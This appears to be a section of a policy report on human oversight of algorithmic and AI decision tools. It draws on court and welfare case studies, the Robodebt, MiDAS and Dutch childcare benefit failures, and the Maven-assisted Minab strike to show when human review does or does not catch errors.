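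The paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent acts while people are still trying to follow a long plan. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often gives the objection some support, but those users might also be missing more errors. A better test would be to follow the same supervisors for a year, plant known errors in the agent's work, and compare their detection rate with that of people who still do the task by hand.

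Mitchell and colleagues recommend routinely planting errors to check whether supervisors catch them, with a break or retraining for anyone who misses them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. An agency could reduce this risk by telling supervisors that some errors are tests and revealing which ones afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest regular work without AI, rotating people between tasks, and keeping anyone who benefits from an approval away from the decision. They admit that measuring supervisors' performance is a form of surveillance that employers could misuse.

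### What a supervisor needs in order to intervene

Gaube and colleagues say that to intervene, a person must understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. The studies of plants, cars and agents suggest five more specific conditions: a usable signal, enough time, authority, skill and a safe way to stop.

The signal and the time depend on each other. If Dana's supervisor needs ten minutes to check a debt, checking all 2,000 debts in a month would take 333 hours, which one person can't do in the ten days before the first deductions. The alarm from the earlier cost example, which flags 70% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones, would flag 165 debts, 70 of them false. The supervisor could check them all in less than 28 hours, but would never see the other 30 false debts. Dana's debt would probably be among those 30 if the alarm relied on the same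 wage record as the software.

Authority means being able to cancel a debt or pause the run without first persuading a manager. It also has to be safe for the supervisor to use. A supervisor whose bonus depends on the money recovered has a financial reason not to cancel debts, even with the power to do so.

Supervisors need practice at the underlying work to keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Similarly, a benefits supervisor could calculate several debts a week from the original documents. Bainbridge thought operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice from real failures.

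A weakness in any of these conditions limits what the others can achieve. Here is what might happen to 100 false debts, using invented rates for everything after the alarm:

| Step | Share that passes | False debts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm flags the debt | 70% | 70 |
| The supervisor opens the file before the deduction | 90% | 63 |
| The supervisor recognises the mistake | 50% | 31.5 |
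| The supervisor has the authority to cancel it in time | 80% | 25 |

The supervisor cancels only a quarter of the false debts, although no single step looks disastrous. Even a supervisor who was perfect at spotting mistakes would cancel only about half. An agency that asks only whether its supervisor can cancel a debt would miss most of the problem.

Finally, stopping a system has to leave people safe. Pausing the deductions is safe for Dana because she keeps her full benefit in the meantime, but pausing the software that pays the benefit could leave every claimant without an income. An agent that stops halfway through updating a database may leave the records worse than before, and an aircraft can't safely shut down in flight. The agency therefore has to decide before launch what will happen when someone presses stop. With the death register, for example, payments should continue during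 a pause.

If stopping is safe, the system can stop without waiting for the supervisor, for instance by putting any flagged debt on hold. Bainbridge advised against building a process that can fail faster than people can respond if it has no reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

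## What case records show about officials who decide with AI advice

Records from courts, hotlines and job centres show how officials make real decisions, but researchers can rarely control the conditions and often can't establish which decisions were right. The officials in these records made the final decisions, so their systems were human-in-the-loop. Most of the tools are statistical scores from before 2020, which are far simpler than current AI.

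### A child-welfare hotline with faulty scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and call workers decide whether the county should investigate each report. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that searches public records and predicts whether the child will have to leave home and whether someone will report the family again. Workers see a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of leaving home is 18 or more, the tool flags the report, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

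A fault then made the software read some records as zero, so workers sometimes saw scores that were too high or too low, though usually not by much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the scores that workers should have seen and compares them with what the workers did. It covers 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county had to investigate anyway, such as reports of sexual abuse.

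| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Before launch, would have deserved a flag | 58% |
| After launch, deserved a flag | 71% |
| After launch, had a flag on screen | 66% |
| After launch, had a flag on screen by mistake | 57% |

The tool influenced which reports the workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after launch, but chose more of the high-scoring ones afterwards. They still rejected 43% of the mistaken flags, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

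Workers rejected 43% of the mistaken flags, but they also rejected 34% of all flags, so they would probably have rejected many of the mistaken ones even if the software had worked. A better measure of their skill at detecting mistakes is the gap between how often they rejected mistaken flags and how often they rejected correct ones. That gap is at least nine percentage points, which is real but modest.

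Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score of 11 to 15, they sent on almost 60% of those that deserved a higher score and about 30% of the rest. When a report should have been flagged but showed a score more than 12 points too low, they were still about as likely to send it on as if the flag had appeared. Outside the highest scores, they showed no similar ability to spot scores that were too high. This pattern protects children, but it means some families face an investigation they shouldn't have.

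A "correct" score here is only what the tool would have predicted without the fault, so a worker who disagreed with it may have been right. The services offered by the social workers who visited the families provide a partial check. Among the investigated reports with scores of 11 to 15, they offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers seem to have found families who needed help, rather than just guessing what the tool should have predicted.

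### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants became immediate release without a money bond, but judges could overrule it. In a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform.

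The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted release without a money bond to more than 70% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and others almost never did.

Kentucky elects these judges, and Stevenson and Doleac suspect that this explains much of the judges' behaviour. Voters may punish a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone harmless. If that is right, judges made many of the overrides to protect themselves from voters rather than because of anything they knew about the defendant.

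According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, a 2019 working paper by the economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones.

Judges who often override a tool can still be influenced by it. In a later paper, Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and didn't receive a lenient recommendation. The recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks judges may have expected less blame for mistakes because they could point to the recommendation if a release went wrong. This deference differs from automation bias, because a judge could follow the advice to avoid blame without believing it.

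Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing statewide in 2002. It was meant to identify the quarter of nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion, and the overall diversion rate barely changed, from 34% to 33%.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) tested whether the tool had any effect by comparing offenders just on either side of the cutoff, who should be alike except for the recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool therefore moved punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones. But the study found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending,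 and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them higher scores, whereas judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always complied:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | Under full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of prison or jail | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
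| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

An auditor who checked each override against later reoffending would count much of this leniency as error. In the 2024 published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether the overrides made things worse depends on how a state weighs those two results, so it can't be determined from the override rate alone.

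### A randomised trial in Dane County

At a first court hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a commissioner decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of cases.

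*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases and calls the decision-maker a judge. The data are a slightly updated version of those Kosuke Imai and co-workers first studied in 2023.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
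| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total disagreement** | **30.1%** | **24.5%** |

Most case records don't show how often officials would have made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was not shown and 75.5% when it was, so showing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. An observer who had only the 75.5% figure might conclude that the judge deferred to the tool.

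It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements. If a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every attempt to evaluate decisions that determine which outcomes can be observed.

Randomisation gets around part of it. Imagine two groups of 1,000 defendants, alike because a court formed them at random:

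| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 720 | 700 |
| Of these, commit a new crime | 110 | 100 |
| Of these, commit no crime | 610 | 600 |

With the score, the judge releases 10 fewer people who go on to commit a crime. Apart from chance differences, both groups contain the same number of harmless people, so the judge must also have set bail for 10 more of them. The judge makes 10 fewer mistakes of one kind and 10 more of the other, which leaves the total unchanged. We can work this out without knowing what anyone would have done if not jailed, as long as the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

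Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy and no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override.

The score did worse than the judge, however. No defendants had their bail set by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed, but it would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail. Whether the judge or the score is better depends on how bad each mistake is, as with L and M in the cost formula. For violent crime, the judge does better if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone. For missed court dates, the figure is 1.63. Below those values, the data don't show which is better. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent crime, so a tool that recommends bail often will mostly recommend it for people who wouldn't have hurt anyone.

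The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind current models, so the result is a poor guide to how a model that a court could buy today would perform.

The final results, in Danser, Greiner and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), are similar. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58% when the commissioner didn't. But across all defendants, the rate of new criminal activity was 28% when the commissioner saw the score and 27% when the commissioner didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

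Danser and colleagues think that the score was weak and that bail rarely affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If so, a better score or a better reviewer could not have achieved much. According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), the county planned to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results.

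### Whether overrides by judges add anything

Judges fared worse in a study of bail decisions in another US city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

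This result doesn't strictly contradict the one from Dane County, where the tool, the judge and the comparison were different. But a severity–likelihood matrix would probably assign both places the same oversight, because both were deciding on bail. The Dane County evidence supports keeping a human in the loop over letting the score decide. In the other city, most judges made decisions less accurate when they overrode the tool, and an agency could learn this only by studying its own judges.

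More recently, Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026) reviews research on AI in criminal justice and concludes that decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing.

### Systems that officials almost never override

Three European systems are often cited as examples of the opposite problem. The usual figures are second-hand and best treated as approximate:

| System | What it does | Reported override rate |
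|---|---|---|
| Poland's profiling of unemployed people | Sorts people into three groups that determine what help they can get | 0.58% |
| RisCanvi, in Catalonia | Rates prisoners' risk, including the risk of violent reoffending | 3.2% |
| VioGén, in Spain | Rates the risk that a violent partner will attack again | About 5% |

The Polish figure comes from the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the VioGén figure from an external audit by Eticas, which examines algorithms. The rules around the systems affect the figures, though officials in all three may also have been rubber-stamping the advice.

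Polish job centres began profiling unemployed people in 2014. Staff interviewed each person at a computer and chose from preset answers, including 22 for the question about the main obstacle to finding work. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, which adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile. Unemployed people also had no right of appeal, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. A clerk who doubted a profile therefore had little reason to try to change it. The low rate of changed profiles is good evidence that the human check had almost no effect, but it is weak evidence that clerks trusted the software.

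Spanish police can raise VioGén's rating but not lower it. This rule is sensible if missing a dangerous man is much worse than protecting a woman who didn't need it. But officers who think a rating is too high can't record an override, so the 5% override rate counts only increases and isn't directly comparable with Kentucky's figure.

Officials can also change a result without overriding it. A clerk who enters the answers can choose a different answer and get a different profile, and the system will record full agreement. Override counts can also miss changes made by other people. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight US jurisdictions, points out that both judges and the pretrial officers who administer risk scores can override them. A judge's override rate would leave out any changes the officers had already made.

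### How to interpret an override rate

An override rate combines how often the AI is wrong with how well officials can tell. Suppose four offices each handle 1,000 recommendations:

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides of wrong recommendations | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good software, careful staff | 20 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| B: bad software, deferential staff | 200 | 20 | 16 | 188 |
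| C: bad software, skilled staff | 300 | 300 | 240 | 120 |
| D: good software, staff who override at random | 50 | 300 | 15 | 320 |

Offices A and B both override 2% of recommendations, but B makes more than 20 times as many wrong decisions. Offices C and D both override 30%, but C's staff correct most of the software's errors, while D's staff introduce many more than they correct. If D's staff overrode recommendations out of prejudice instead of at random, the total number of errors might be similar, but the errors would be concentrated in particular groups.

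Reviewing overrides, as many agencies would do, distinguishes C from D, because 80% of C's overrides were justified and only 5% of D's. It does not distinguish A from B, because 80% of overrides were justified in both. B's problem is the 184 wrong recommendations that staff accepted, which a manager who reads only overrides will never see. An agency with a low override rate should therefore spend most of its checking on cases where the official agreed with the AI.

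The records suggest what other data to collect:

| To find out | An agency needs | Where the records come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Whether officials would have decided the same way without the AI | Decisions by the same officials without its advice, ideally in random cases | Dane County |
| Whether they notice bad advice | Their response to errors that someone else can identify | Allegheny County |
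| Whether they treat groups differently | Override rates for people with the same score, by group | Kentucky |
| Whether they disagree with the prediction or have another aim | Reasons for each decision, and patterns in who gets leniency | Virginia |

None of these is enough alone. Two people with the same score can differ in ways that only the official saw, so a gap between groups is a reason to read the files rather than proof of prejudice. The reasons officials write down may also be excuses. In Dana's agency, a manager could hide the software's figure in a random tenth of cases, ask caseworkers to calculate the debt themselves, and have someone else recheck a sample of cases with and without the figure. A caseworker would still decide every case, so nobody would lose any protection.

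A high override rate can also be a legal problem. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge, in a case about the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, found that judges there departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. An appeals court agreed that the system was unconstitutional because individual bail decisions were arbitrary in practice. The override rate alone wouldn't have proved that, but officials who depart from most recommendations or accept nearly all of them need to be able to explain why.

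### What officials had that volunteers lacked

The Allegheny workers responded differently to good and bad advice, which people in the experiments on AI advice mostly failed to do. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that access to other information was a key reason. The workers heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which contained hundreds of pieces of information, including the correct history behind many of the faulty inputs. They also had time to look, while Green and Chen's volunteers had little time and no extra records.

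Having more information can't be the whole explanation, because bail judges also know more than volunteers do, yet most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied still chose their overrides badly. The type of mistake probably matters too. A call worker can look up whether a family has had earlier contact with the county, but a judge has no way to check whether a defendant will commit a crime next month. Dana's debt is closer to the family's history, since it can be checked. But Allegheny's software misread good records, while the software in Dana's agency correctly reads a misleading one, so her caseworker would have to phone her or her employer to get the kind of information that call workers got from the hotline call.

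Allegheny's supervisors may have helped too. The approval rule made it harder to reject a flag, which could have encouraged deference, but it also gave workers a reason to discuss doubtful cases with a supervisor. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on such relationships, and that AI can weaken them by making professionals feel too certain to consult a colleague. We can't separate the rule's two effects in the Allegheny data because the rule applied to every flag.

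The tool gave workers a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether this was good or bad. If workers had seen the inputs, one of them might have noticed the fault, or they might have decided they didn't need to open the original records.

The call workers had also learned to assess reports before the tool existed. The data end 17 months after launch, too early to show how well workers would do if they had never worked without a score. Bainbridge's warning about the second generation of plant operators applies to such workers, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that new staff may need training in how to use the other records.

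## Public programmes that failed, and what oversight they had

Unlike override rates, court rulings and official inquiries can show what an agency knew before its software harmed anyone. Detailed records of this kind exist for Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in the US state of Michigan, and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands. All three benefit programmes used fixed rules or statistical models from before 2020, which were far simpler than current AI.

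### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that Australia's federal government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes the steps:

1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared to the benefits agency, Centrelink.
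2. If the two differed, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures by a deadline.
3. If the person didn't explain the difference, the software divided the tax office's figure evenly between the fortnights of employment, recalculated the benefit and sent a debt notice.
4. If the person didn't pay, the government could take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts.

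The third step, known as income averaging, caused most of the problems. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so an average can make someone appear to owe money they don't owe. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly declaring no income. If the employer's record listed the job as lasting the whole year, the software would spread the wages over 26 fortnights at A$500 each. The person would seem to have hidden A$6,500 while on benefits.

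Before launching its online system in July 2016, Centrelink used averaging only as a last resort. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, 2017), a paper by staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes the older process. A compliance officer handled every case, asked for payslips, and usually wrote to the employer if the person couldn't supply them. Officers managed about 20,000 cases a year. The online system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected it to carry out 783,000 assessments in its first financial year, which would have taken the officers about 39 years at their earlier pace.

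From July 2016, the usual process for raising a debt was close to human-out-of-the-loop. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, taken from the official inquiry, includes the finding that the scheme aimed "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side. Recipients could prevent a debt by finding their old payslips, but this gave them the officer's job and was not oversight. They might have moved house and never received the letter, or their employer might have refused to help. Some had to account for wages from six financial years earlier.

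Staff did work on some cases. BTW Media points out that the scheme began with a manual version in 2015 and later brought staff back into the process, so no single tier of oversight describes all four years. But staff could not always correct the errors they saw. A whistleblower said in early 2017 that officers weren't allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided.

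Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

### Could a matrix have caught Robodebt?

The department had evidence that errors were likely. It ran a pilot, and according to the Royal Commission's reading of it, extracted in Self Employed Australia, 60% of interventions at full scale could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. The department's own guidelines already acknowledged that averaging could give the wrong figure for people with irregular work. The severity of the harm was also foreseeable, since the debts fell on people who were, or had recently been, poor enough to need benefits.

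That is high severity and high probability on Singapore's grid, and ASEAN recommends human-in-the-loop oversight for that combination. A major consequence with that likelihood would rate high on the Australian government's current five-by-five grid.

But a rating depends on what the assessor knows. The 2015 Cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income wouldn't change. It also left out a late-2014 warning from government lawyers that averaging might not be lawful. Someone who filled in a matrix from that proposal could honestly have rated false debts unlikely. There was a strong motive not to look further, because the government expected the wider budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

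Whether HITL would have prevented the harm depends on what the approver had to check. The 2021 ruling declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The declaration doesn't mention automation, so an officer who approved a debt after looking only at the averaged figure would have made the same unlawful decision as the software, at greater expense. Requiring officers to obtain payslips first would have prevented most of the false debts, but it would also have made it impossible to process 783,000 cases a year. The programme's savings depended on skipping this work, which had made the earlier human check useful.

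The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which deal directly with automated decisions. Those two call for a clear route to review, plain explanations, business rules that independent experts can inspect, and a body to audit automated systems. Neither requires a person to approve each decision, although a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". Other recommendations would attach legal advice to budget proposals, involve frontline staff in designing programmes, and generally hold off recovery while a person disputes a debt. These measures seem to match what went wrong better than a general call for a human in the loop.

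### Why outside review took so long to stop it

Robodebt had plenty of human review after debts were issued. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected income averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither appealed against them nor changed the scheme, so each decision helped only the person who had brought the case, and the software kept issuing the same kind of debt to other people.

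The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 too. Meers and colleagues wrote that the debts were accurate given the information the department had when it raised them, but that conclusion is no longer accepted. The Royal Commission later found that government departments had concealed critical information from the Ombudsman, including the 2014 legal advice.

The scheme ended only after the government conceded a test case in November 2019. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a first class action settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more in a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what it had hoped to save.

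The tribunal could correct a result but couldn't pause the run. Appeals are often the only safeguard left under HOOTL, and they work well for scattered errors. When many errors have the same cause, somebody needs to notice that 29 appeals were about the same mistake and have the authority to suspend the rule. The Royal Commission's proposal that officials track significant tribunal decisions and send them to senior staff would meet the first need.

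### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people had committed unemployment benefit fraud. It followed a period of pressure on the state's unemployment agency. Michigan Public (2011) reported that an audit had estimated that missed overpayments and fraud cost $260 million.

A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS* (2019). The software looked for discrepancies in a claimant's records and sent a questionnaire. If the claimant gave an answer that the rules treated as a sign of fraud, or failed to reply in time, the system could issue a fraud finding by itself. Failing to reply also counted against claimants in Australia. State law allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a claimant who was overpaid $2,000 could owe $10,000 in repayment and penalties.

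Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) dates the false accusations from October 2013 to August 2015. The state later reviewed its findings in two batches, which makes MiDAS unusually informative about human involvement:

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Findings of fraud that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
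| With some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 47.5% |

The first error rate comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the second from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Staff may have helped reduce the error rate, but the comparison doesn't show that they halved it, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Staff could have received the cases with stronger evidence, or with claimants who had replied. "Some staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single click. The second figure is more useful as a warning, because nearly half of the reviewed fraud findings were wrong even with staff involved.

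Wage averaging helps explain this. The agency had originally averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the cases it reversed in the second batch, so about 4,900 people were accused partly through the same shortcut that Australia used. Staff who relied on the averaged figure could not see which weeks a person had worked.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that indicate a second fault, a major problem with importing data, so the $47 million system often accused people without all the information it needed. A reviewer who used only MiDAS would have had the same gaps, but one who opened the original records might have found the missing data, as Allegheny County's call workers did.

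The agency could easily have learned the likelihood of error before launch. If 93% of automatic findings were wrong, a check of 50 test cases would have turned up about 46 mistakes. The death register's errors were rare, but those in MiDAS could have been found by spending an afternoon or two on some old files. With a severe penalty and errors that common, any of the published matrices with a HITL tier would have placed MiDAS in it. HITL would probably have prevented some of the harm, but the 47.5% figure makes it hard to believe it would have prevented most.

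Appeals gave little protection. The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. Innocent people have more reason to appeal, so this figure alone doesn't establish the system's error rate, but the later review of automatic cases gave almost the same result. The auditor also found that the agency hadn't given people proper notice, so some couldn't appeal in time. Counting only successful appeals would therefore have missed everyone who never learned of the fraud finding against them.

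Michigan's unemployment agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency promised to have employees double-check the system's findings. In effect, Michigan moved from human-out-of-the-loop to human-in-the-loop for new cases, but the agency was still reviewing old ones in mid-2017.

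### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case differs from the other two because officials were already in the loop. The tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, began using a self-learning model in 2013 to score applications for the risk of errors and fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review, but the official received no information about why the score was high. One of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, a use of nationality that the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory in 2020.

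The model was not the only way families came under suspicion. Investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects. In 2017, the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped on suspicion, before it had established what each of them had done. A gate protects people only if the default, when the official does nothing, is in their favour. Dana keeps her money while her file waits for a caseworker, but these families went without theirs.

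The debts were so large mainly because of the law and how officials and courts read it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost, and if they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority could reclaim the benefit for the entire year. If a family received €9,000 and had receipts for all but €200 of its own share, a careful official who found no fraud would still demand the full €9,000. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this approach for years and abandoned it in October 2019.

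Tens of thousands of parents became victims, and some were in debt for years. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021 and offered victims at least €30,000 each.

Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly in one of the group investigations and should compensate the parents, but the authority didn't follow her advice. Reclaiming a year of childcare benefit from a family is clearly severe, and the authority could have estimated the likelihood of wrongly suspecting someone by checking a random sample of the model's selections. Applying the matrix would have led the authority to choose HITL, which it was already using.

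### What an approver could have corrected

The three cases give different answers to the same questions:

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier in practice | Close to HOOTL from July 2016, with more staff in other versions | HOOTL for more than 20,000 findings, some staff involvement in about 28,000 | HITL for applications the model selected |
| Evidence of likelihood available early | A pilot implying that 60% of interventions would create doubtful debts | None published, but a small test would have been enough | A random check of selected families was possible |
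| Tier a matrix would suggest | HITL | HITL | HITL |
| Would that tier have prevented the harm? | Mostly, if officers had to obtain real pay records; otherwise no | Partly | No, because it was already in place |

The lack of human review made Robodebt and MiDAS worse. Both programmes sent people letters instead of investigating their cases, on a scale no group of investigators could have matched. Even a mediocre reviewer would have slowed the false accusations, which has some value when the rule behind them is wrong.

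The other causes needed different remedies. An approver can't make an unlawful calculation lawful, and one who repeatedly refuses to apply it may be replaced. Someone with legal authority has to examine the rule behind the calculation before launch and again when a tribunal rejects it. In the Dutch case, even this review would have been difficult while the highest administrative court supported the rule.

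A separate problem is that people in all three programmes had to disprove an official suspicion, often with documents they no longer had. When the claimant must disprove a debt, a missing payslip confirms it, whereas the recovery would stop if the agency had to prove the debt. In many of these cases, who bears the burden of proof matters more than the oversight tier, because it determines what a reviewer should do with an incomplete file. Dana's caseworker could be diligent and still approve the €600 debt if the agency treats an unexplained difference as an overpayment.

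Pressure to recover money is harder to fix, since it affects the reviewers too. According to the Royal Commission, Robodebt's managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. Reviewers with those targets would have had a strong incentive to work quickly and agree with the software. It would help to judge reviewers' performance separately from the money recovered, although they could still face pressure from a minister who has already promised the savings.

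### Maven and the strike on Minab

Military targeting can cause far more severe harm than any benefit decision, and no refund can reverse that harm. Every matrix with a HITL tier would put targeting in that tier. In the US–Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled system that helps staff identify and select targets. Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

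That is one target every 86 seconds. Approval by a single person at that pace would have meant very little, but a large military can divide the work among many people. If a proper check of one target takes two hours, a thousand checks need 2,000 hours, or 250 people each working an eight-hour shift. Planners could also have checked many of the targets in the weeks before the war, though a building's use can change between the check and the strike. The pace therefore doesn't prove that people were rubber-stamping, but the claim of human approval is hard to assess without knowing how many people checked the targets, when they did it and what they looked at.

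On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), published in September, puts the reported toll at more than 120 children and says the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

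The role of AI remains in dispute. The main claims are:

- **Maven recommended the site.** Bloomberg reported this, according to EconoTimes.
- **Several failures combined.** Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than this, since AI was one cause among several.
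- **A person made the decision.** The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed this. He was giving his opinion, and didn't present findings from the inquiry.
- **The software wasn't at fault.** Palantir says there is no evidence that it was, as Outlook India (September 2026) reported in "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery".

The Pentagon hadn't published its findings by late November, so it's too early to say how much Maven contributed. But these claims conflict less than they appear to. A person could have made the final decision while relying too much on a recommendation, and the software could have worked as designed but used old information. If both are true, the strike fully met the definition of HITL, and the human approval didn't prevent it.

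Checking a recommendation against the old satellite images that produced it would not reveal the error, just as checking Dana's debt against the misleading wage record would not. A recent image, a map of schools or a call to somebody who knows the town could help. According to The Yeshiva World, US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI checks could be an improvement if they compare the target with newer and independent sources, but they will repeat the mistake if they only reread the same files faster.

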